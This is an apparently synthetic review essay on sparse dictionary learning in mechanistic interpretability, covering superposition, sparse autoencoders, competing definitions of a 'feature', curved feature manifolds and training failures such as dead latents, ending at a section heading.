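# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability and the case for a unified theory of sparse dictionary learning

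## What is a sparse dictionary, and why do researchers use one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the process that trains a language model, but they don't design the procedure the trained model uses to answer a question, which is encoded in billions of numerical weights. Sparse dictionary learning is the field's most popular tool for analyzing that procedure. It expresses a network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one thing the network represents, but they disagree about how often it does.

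Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in the 29-author review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, have the slightly different goal of translating the inner computations into algorithms that humans can follow, so a method could meet one standard but not the other.

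Sharkey and colleagues split reverse engineering into three steps. They think these steps apply as much to an engine or a piece of software as to a neural network. The researcher breaks the object into simpler parts (decomposition), forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact (description), and tests those hypotheses (validation). When a test fails, the researcher revises the hypothesis or divides the object into different parts.

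Sparse dictionaries belong to the decomposition step, and are meant to find a network's parts without anyone naming them in advance. Many researchers instead start from human concepts and search the network for each one, but networks sometimes use methods nobody would think to look for. For example, a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) relied on Fourier transforms, a technique from signal analysis, and researchers only recognised this afterwards.

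### Why not read the neurons one at a time?

A network processes an input by passing lists of numbers from layer to layer. The list computed at one point in the network for one input is called an activation, and it can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Papers in this literature often refer to two places in the network, the residual stream and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. The MLP sublayer is a block of neurons inside a layer, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

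Neurons look like the natural parts of a network, and early researchers studied them individually. This sometimes worked in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to say what they are for. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads, the larger components that move information between tokens, are polysemantic too.

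A natural explanation, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that the network's units of meaning lie along directions that don't line up with the coordinate axes. Each neuron is one axis, so it responds partly to every direction that has a positive component along that axis. There is little reason to expect alignment in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents words. If we apply a random invertible linear map to the embeddings and build its inverse into the weights that take them as input, the model behaves identically, although every coordinate now means something else.

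This picture rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Call the units of meaning that the network itself uses its features (the definition is in dispute). The hypothesis is that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in activation space, and that when several features are present with strengths $x_i$, the activation is the sum

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

So concepts combine by addition, and a stronger concept has a longer vector. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to activations has to be linear; the features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this idea, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all do. They consider the strong version false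 for some models, but the weak version has a good deal of support.

### Superposition, and three directions in a plane

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. If features are directions, the space can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, it looks like a faint activation of the features it overlaps with.

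Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in small networks trained on synthetic data. Each feature in their data was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then recover them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how rarely the features occurred:

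- When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five) it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

The case of three equally important features in two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Elhage and colleagues note that the best arrangement when the features are equally sparse is an equilateral triangle, that is, three unit directions 120 degrees apart:

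$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The inner product of any two feature directions is $-\tfrac12$, which is the interference between them. We read a feature off an activation by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The activation is $w_1$, and the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative interference to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are the original feature strengths. Two dimensions can therefore carry three features without loss, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

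Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1. The activation is $w_1 + w_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and after the cut the reading is 0.5, 0.5, 0. The right features appear in the reading, but at half their strength. If the strengths are unequal, the weaker feature can be missed. With strength 1 for feature 1 and 0.4 for feature 2, the second projection is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the cut sets to 0. If all three features are active with strength 1, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

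So the scheme works better the less often features are active together. If each of the three is independently active on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to four in seven. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

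The triangle also produces polysemantic neurons. Its first coordinate is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two, so that "neuron" responds to all three features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, which makes them weaker evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model's prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

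### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, older tools for finding structure in data cannot undo superposition. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which data vary most, never returns more directions than there are dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning, which can return more, assumes that each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a large unknown set and tries to recover that set from the activations alone.

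Researchers usually learn a sparse dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained to reconstruct activations through a wide but mostly inactive middle layer. The SAE learns the units of that layer, called latents, which may or may not match features of the network under study. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. They trained it on 8 billion activations while keeping the language model fixed.

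An activation $x$ first meets the encoder. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, this subtracts a learned offset $b_{pre}$, multiplies by a matrix $W_{enc}$ with one row per latent, and adds a second offset. Each row acts as a template, and the result is a score for how well the activation matches it. An activation rule then decides which latents stay on. The simplest rule is ReLU:

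$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions, each multiplied by how active its latent is:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers together to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

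The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Researchers would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty is a smooth substitute, but it has side effects. The SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the decoder directions longer and the latents smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of each direction. The penalty also causes shrinkage. For a single latent with a unit direction and a true strength $a$, the value that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$, which is always too low.

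Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty by using TopK, an activation rule from 2013 work on autoencoders. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. In their tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with scale. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, no matter how complex its activation is.

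Suppose an SAE for the triangle has three latents whose encoder rows and decoder columns are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, with no offsets. When one feature is active, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly. When two are active at strength 1, the two matching latents are each 0.5 and the output is half as long as it should be. The activation still contains the missing information, because a slower method that searched for the smallest non-negative combination of the three directions that produces the activation would find strengths 1 and 1. Bricken and colleagues considered stronger methods like this and decided against them, partly because SAEs scale to huge datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot read. The second reason seems good, but choosing a simple encoder on that basis means guessing what the network can do.

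A low loss does not prove that the dictionary is the right one. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, but would be useless. Researchers therefore also describe and validate the latents. They look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, guess its meaning, and then change the latent to see whether the network's output changes as that meaning would suggest. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds mainly to apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the network's prediction of the letter "s" fell the most, as expected, since "s" follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in many possessives. Other latents are harder to interpret. The same researchers had GPT-4 describe latents and scored each description by how well it predicted the latent's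 activity. The first five latents in one dictionary got correlations of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Two related models share most of the SAE's structure. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines a transcoder as a model that takes the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to predict the sublayer's output instead of reconstructing the input. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which shares one set of latents across several layers or several models.

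### From the visual cortex to GPT-4

In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on photographs of natural scenes and got dictionary entries that resembled the edge detectors of the visual cortex. Dictionary learning then became a standard problem in signal processing. Researchers were using it on language models by 2021, when Yun and colleagues applied it to all of a model's residual-stream layers at once.

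Lee Sharkey and others published an interim report on SAEs in 2022, shortly after *Toy Models of Superposition* had named dictionary learning as one way to get features out of superposition. In autumn 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, and then Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, showed that SAE latents were generally easier to interpret than neurons. Both groups used small models, and Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with a single layer.

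In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were alive, meaning that they activated at least once in 10 million tokens, an early sign that SAEs can be hard to train. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Transcoders appeared in June 2024 and crosscoders in October. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to follow a model's features over the course of its training, which is hard to do with separate SAEs for each stage because their latents do not correspond.

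### What the review leaves open

By January 2025, when the review by Sharkey and colleagues first appeared, the use of sparse dictionaries had spread much faster than the justification for it. Sharkey and colleagues say the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, which is what a dictionary is supposed to find. They allow that confused concepts can still be useful in practice. Bricken and colleagues had earlier stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

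Without a definition, it is hard to say what would make a decomposition correct. The latents an SAE finds depend on its training data. In one case the review cites, SAEs trained on ordinary text lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. This dependence is a problem for those who had hoped SAEs would identify a network's fundamental units. The review calls for firmer theoretical foundations, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Tang and colleagues, tries to supply some by treating dictionary methods as one mathematical problem.

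Interpretations of latents are also hard to validate. People can find a plausible story in the top-activating examples for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a latent is a real part of the network. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They want harder tests, such as predicting what happens when someone alters a component, checking methods on networks whose workings are already known, and comparing those methods fairly with other tools on real tasks.

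Their remaining worry would apply even to a perfect dictionary. An SAE decomposes activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the computation that a network's weights and nonlinearities carry out. Someone who knew every feature present before and after a layer would still have to find out how the layer turns the first set into the second.

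## What counts as a feature?

A researcher who reports a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in a language model could be referring to the bridge as something the model represents, or to whatever inside the model represents it, such as a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers use "feature" for both, and separates the two with terms from philosophy. The content of a representation is what it stands for outside the model, such as the bridge, a curve in an image or a positive sentiment. The vehicle is the internal signal that carries the content and takes part in the computation.

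Surveys of the field disagree on whether a feature is content or a vehicle. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats it as content, defining a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input, so "animal" and "pet" are features of the token "dog". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors. This definition is closer to a vehicle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) has the clearest usage, with "feature" for the pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it, and "feature activation" for how strongly the pattern is present.

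The distinction affects experimental results. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from the network's activations using linear probes, simple classifiers that look for one direction per property. Probes for white against black stones were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone", applied to the same activations, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A likely explanation is that a stone's colour depends on both whether the stone is mine and whose turn it is, and no single direction can express that either-or combination. Whether the network represents the board linearly therefore depends on how the board is described.

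### Five candidates for the vehicle

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what evidence interpretability claims need, list four things that researchers call features: neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and circuit components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a deliberately broad fifth. (Some researchers look for the parts in a network's weights instead.)

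The oldest definition treats each neuron as a feature. This works for a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards blue-related text when someone increases its activation. There is reason to expect such neurons inside an MLP sublayer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so gives the individual axes a special role. But the definition fails for polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, because it counts both concepts as one feature. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and interventions on it affect the behaviour associated with both. Many neurons that researchers call polysemantic have met only the first condition.

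A second definition makes a feature a direction $v$ in activation space such that the projection $v^{T}a$ of an activation $a$ varies systematically with some property of interest. This definition allows for superposition, since a plane can contain three such directions, as in the triangle. But a projection can track a property that the network hardly uses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of parts of speech in the language model BERT. Linear probes predict whether a word is a noun or a verb with over 97% accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information that the probes relied on, BERT's word predictions barely got worse. Probes of similar capacity also do well on random labels. The direction therefore counts as a feature under this definition, although BERT may make little use of it.

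According to Joshi and colleagues, "feature" is now most commonly used to mean a latent of a trained dictionary. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) explicitly adopt this definition in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. It is practical because anyone can inspect the same latent and argue about it, and nobody has to name the concept in advance. But it also means that an SAE can never miss a feature or invent one, because whatever it learns is a feature by definition. If a larger dictionary splits one latent into five, the original latent and the five new ones are all features.

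Ronge and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by asking separately whether a latent represents a human concept. They use two criteria from work by Freiesleben. The latent must activate on instances of the concept in the input, and manipulating it must change the role the concept plays in the prediction. For instance, a latent represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot add without it.

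Researchers who study circuits may define a feature as a node in a circuit. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components or representational units and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Nodes describe induction heads well, because what these pairs of attention heads do, which is help a model learn from patterns in its prompt, is more informative than what they represent. But this definition of a feature is too loose, since a node can be a whole MLP sublayer, which researchers would not call a unit of meaning. Smaller nodes are typically directions or latents, and the definition then becomes circular because it relies on another definition of a feature.

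Barez and colleagues define a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure can have any shape, including a curve or surface. The causal requirement rules out BERT's part-of-speech direction if removing it really changes nothing. However, too many structures can satisfy the definition. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only structure that does so, or capture all of how the model represents refusal.

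In the triangle, suppose one feature is active at a time, and take any direction less than 30 degrees from $w_1$. Its projection is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two, so it predicts feature 1 perfectly. Adding it to an empty activation raises the reading for feature 1 and leaves the others at zero, so it is also causally relevant. Every such direction meets both conditions, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the one the network was built with. Joshi and colleagues are even more permissive, since they call any subspace a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

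### Weak and strong linearity

Dictionary methods mostly assume the second definition. Lee and colleagues counted papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 5 up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of those papers justify a tool by assuming the hypothesis, without testing it.

Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with splitting the linear representation hypothesis into a strong form (all features are linear) and a weak form (some are). A single counterexample refutes the strong form. They think the weak form is harder to handle, since almost nothing could refute it and a success with one feature doesn't justify a claim about the next. Studies also define the same feature differently, with one treating "gender" as the step from "king" to "queen" and another as bias in sentences about a nurse. Among the results they list, researchers found that two models linearly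 represented relations between things often mentioned together, such as countries and capitals, but found no such representation for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues propose tying every linearity claim to a particular model, a place inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. This seems right, although it replaces one general hypothesis with many narrow ones.

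*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) has a more exact version. Let $f(x)$ be the activation for input $x$, with $d$ numbers. The hypothesis is that for every input

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where $A$ is a well-behaved matrix with one column for each of $M$ features, and $z(x)$ is a list of $M$ non-negative strengths of which at most $K$ are above zero. The conditions on $M$, $K$ and $A$ matter more than the equation. Without them, the useless dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, with one entry per activation, would satisfy the equation for any network whatsoever.

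The equation is a claim about how the network stores features. A separate claim is that the network can read them linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the two and proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if both hold. The triangle always satisfies the first claim, but it satisfies the second only when one feature is active at a time.

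*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but says there is abundant evidence that some human-interpretable features are approximately linear. The version it rejects is more demanding than Smith's, since it also requires the directions to be universal, scalable and disentangled, but there are counterexamples to Smith's version too.

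### Days on a circle

The best-known examples of features that aren't single directions date from 2024. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and the months, as points around a circle. Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent units, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, and found token position encoded in concentric layers, like an onion. A single direction can't separate these layers, because an inner layer's projections onto it all fall within the range of an outer layer's.

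Each day on the circle is still linear when taken separately. If seven days sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1 and we project them onto the direction for Wednesday, Wednesday's projection is 1, Tuesday's and Thursday's are about 0.62, and the other four are negative, so a threshold at 0.8 picks out Wednesday. Seven directions with one active at a time even satisfy $f(x) = A\,z(x)$, if we let the columns of $A$ overlap that much. But this linear description leaves out how the days are related. Suppose adding a fixed vector $v$ moved every day to the next, as adding one vector supposedly turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Seven steps lead back to the starting day, so $7v = 0$ and $v$ must be zero. Moving one day ahead therefore takes a rotation, and "which day it is" can't be a one-dimensional feature, even though "it is Wednesday" can be a linear one.

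Researchers can keep most of the additive picture by letting each feature have more than one dimension. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses the form

$$x = \sum_i S_i f_i$$

where the columns of the matrix $S_i$ span the subspace that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is a point in that subspace, equal to zero on most inputs. For the weekdays, $S_i$ has two columns and $f_i$ is a point on the circle. A one-dimensional feature has a single column. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, work with a sum of curved, low-dimensional shapes, which gives back the ordinary linear hypothesis if every shape is a ray from the origin.

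Bhalla and colleagues looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. They chose concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature and age, wrote a template sentence with a slot for the value, and applied principal component analysis to the activations at layer 19. The activations formed smooth shapes in which nearby points had similar meanings. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness along the other dimension. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

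This is good evidence that the model uses these regions of its activation space. It is weaker evidence that the curvature matters, because a model with a separate direction for each day might also shift smoothly as one direction faded out and another faded in. The result also depends on the choice of concepts, since varying one continuous quantity in an otherwise fixed sentence has a fair chance of producing a smooth curve. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) acknowledges that the shapes it shows were cherry-picked in about an hour of filtering. One of the first four latents without filtering had words like "global" on one side and words like "believe" on the other. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call the word "manifold" (the mathematical term for a smooth shape of this sort) partly convention and partly hope. Curved features exist, but nobody has established what share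 of a model's features are curved.

### What a dictionary of single directions does to a circle

A standard SAE adds up directions with non-negative strengths. Two directions can reach only the wedge between them, so an SAE without offsets needs at least three to cover a circle around the origin. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough, and every point on the circle is then an exact combination of at most two of them. For example, the point on the circle halfway between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $w_1 + w_2$.

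The triangle produced this same activation earlier, when features 1 and 2 were both on. We can't tell from one activation whether it represents two features at once or one position on a curved feature. We might be able to tell from many activations, because strengths on a circle trade off in a fixed way, while separate features can vary independently.

The usual training loss also pushes an SAE away from the solution with the fewest latents. If two neighbouring directions are an angle $\alpha$ apart, the strengths for the point midway between them add up to $1/\cos(\alpha/2)$. This sum is 2 with three latents, 1.11 with seven and 1.006 with thirty. The L1 penalty grows with the sum, so an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by dividing the circle into narrower pieces. The incentive is even stronger if the SAE may use only one latent per point. The worst squared error with $n$ latents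 is then $\sin^2(\pi/n)$, which is 19% of the squared length for seven latents and about 1% for thirty.

Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, and contrast it with capture, in which the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on the shape. They tested the difference on synthetic data made from known shapes in 128 dimensions, using dictionaries of 512 latents. Capture was best when the SAE used about four latents per input. With fewer, the SAE shattered each shape across unrelated groups of latents. With more, many redundant latents fired at every point and each became less specific, which they call dilution. SAEs on real models also looked diluted, splitting some parts of a shape too finely and covering others several times.

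They also prove a condition under which an idealised sparse decoder is sure to capture a shape. For a shape in a plane, the overlap between any two dictionary directions must be below 1/3. The directions for neighbouring days in a seven-way tiling overlap by 0.62, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a dictionary that has already tiled the circle.

An SAE can still reconstruct the activations well, and Bhalla and colleagues stress that one with low error must preserve the geometry somewhere in its latents. But interpreting latents one at a time obscures that geometry. A latent for Wednesday looks like a complete feature, even though it covers only one of seven days on a circle. Increasing it lengthens the activation vector and moves it off the circle, whereas moving towards Thursday would require a rotation. Many sets of latents can tile a circle equally well, which could be one reason why dictionaries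 differ between training runs.

Bhalla and colleagues try to group the latents that represent the same shape afterwards, using statistics on which latents are active together. Latents that each cover a different part of a shape tend not to be active together, while latents that jointly capture a shape tend to be. The method recovered the known groups in synthetic data. They consider this kind of repair unreliable on real models, because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but they see it as the best option until someone designs a better decomposition.

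### Six standards for a correct decomposition

The definitions differ on when a decomposition is right, and the weekday circle is a convenient case for comparing them. The last row is the definition from *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*.

| If a feature is | a decomposition is correct when | and the weekday circle is |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron | it gives the concept for each neuron | several neurons that each respond to several days |
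| a linear direction | it lists the directions whose projections track properties | seven overlapping directions, in no order |
| a dictionary latent | few active latents rebuild the activations well | as many features as the SAE spends on it |
| a circuit node | it contains the parts that produce a chosen behaviour | one node or more for a task about dates, none for other tasks |
| a causally relevant structure | every part predicts and affects its concept | a circle, or a plane, or seven directions |
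| an irreducible unit | no part splits into simpler factors | one two-dimensional feature |

Only the last row gives the answer most people would want, but it is the hardest to apply. Showing that a feature can't be split requires ruling out every possible split, and different tests of what counts as "simpler" could give conflicting results.

### Is a confused concept good enough?

One could reasonably reply that sciences often make progress with poorly defined concepts. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, choosing the level that suits their purpose without asking which is the real one. On this view, feature splitting may be harmless, since a coarse dictionary and a fine one could describe the same network at two levels.

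The comparison with biology works for nested levels, such as cells inside organs. It works less well for two dictionaries of the same size that decompose the same activations differently, where neither is made of the other's parts. Pluralism also leaves open which decompositions are bad. Williams and colleagues do want to reject some, and they judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

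Joshi and colleagues call an explanation instrumentally adequate if it works for a purpose such as predicting or steering behaviour, and ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there. They think much interpretability research shows that an explanation is adequate and implies that it is also faithful, for instance when a paper moves from "this probe predicts the label" to "the model has this concept".

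Whether the confusion matters therefore depends on the claim. Someone who wants a direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests can test it on new prompts without deciding whether it is "the" refusal feature. An estimate of the total number of features, however, has no clear meaning if one circle can count as one feature, seven or thirty. Templeton and colleagues believed that even their largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, and Ronge and colleagues object that nobody has said precisely what a complete set would be.

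Claims that a model lacks a feature are even harder to support, and they matter most for safety. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in a dictionary can't conclude from this alone that the model doesn't represent deception. The auditor would also need to know what forms such a representation could take, including forms that a dictionary of single directions would split across several latents.

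## What goes wrong when dictionaries are trained on real models?

A trained dictionary can lose part of the activation, waste latents, split concepts awkwardly, or change between training runs. Better engineering has almost eliminated dead latents in language models, and work from 2026 removes much of the distortion caused by a few extreme activation values. Engineering has made less progress on the other failures.

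### How much of the activation is lost?

To find out what an SAE misses, researchers replace the network's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. When Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common scale, where 0% is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is the network's normal loss. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor SAE can score well on this scale, so the comparison with compute is more informative.

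Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but by less each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary from 768 latents up to 98,304. The first doubling cut the mean squared error by 18% and the last by 6%. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted much better with a constant term, representing error that no increase in size would remove. They suggested that activations might contain noise, or structure other than sparse features.

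The leftover error is partly predictable from the activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 activations to the SAE errors on them, and tested the maps on held-out activations. A map typically predicted about half the variance in the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. Linear probes predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

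Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of Gemma 2, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active latents held fixed. This error also made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size. An SAE trained on it alone reconstructed it poorly, and its latents were less interpretable, which suggests that the error contains few features a larger dictionary would learn. A slower, more careful search for the active latents barely reduced the error, while adding information from SAEs on earlier layers helped more.

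Newer SAEs still miss a noticeable share of the variance in a model's activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that left 11% of the variance unexplained with 64 active latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) excluded the direction with the most variance and found that their SAEs, also with 64 active latents, left 12–33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Their dictionaries were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones trained on more data would probably do better. Neither figure is directly comparable with GPT-4's 10%, because a small loss of variance can damage predictions a lot or very little.

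### Latents that never activate

Dead latents used to be one of the main practical obstacles. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Bricken and colleagues had used resampling, which periodically reinitializes dead latents to point towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

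Training settings that work on one kind of network can still fail on another. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with identical settings on GPT-2 and the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3. On the protein model ESM3, between 20% and 80% died, depending on the layer.

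They traced the difference to dimensions of the activation that have a large and nearly constant value on every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight for that dimension happens to start at −0.01 gets −10 added to its score on every input. The other dimensions almost never make up for this, so the latent is dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio

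$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\sigma$ lists how much each dimension varies between tokens. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never made it into the top $k$ at the start of training.

Training can revive these latents, because the SAE's learned offset gradually moves towards the average activation. This is very slow when $\gamma$ is high, and in experiments 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss speeds up the recovery of latents that are dead only because others score higher in the TopK selection, but not of latents whose scores are always negative. A simpler fix is to subtract the average activation before training, which cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3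 and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3. Some protein and genomic layers have dead latents even then, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance removes these remaining dead latents.

The problem of dead latents looks close to solved for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without them on every language model they tried. A dictionary with no dead latents can still be bad in other ways.

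### Latents that are active nearly all the time

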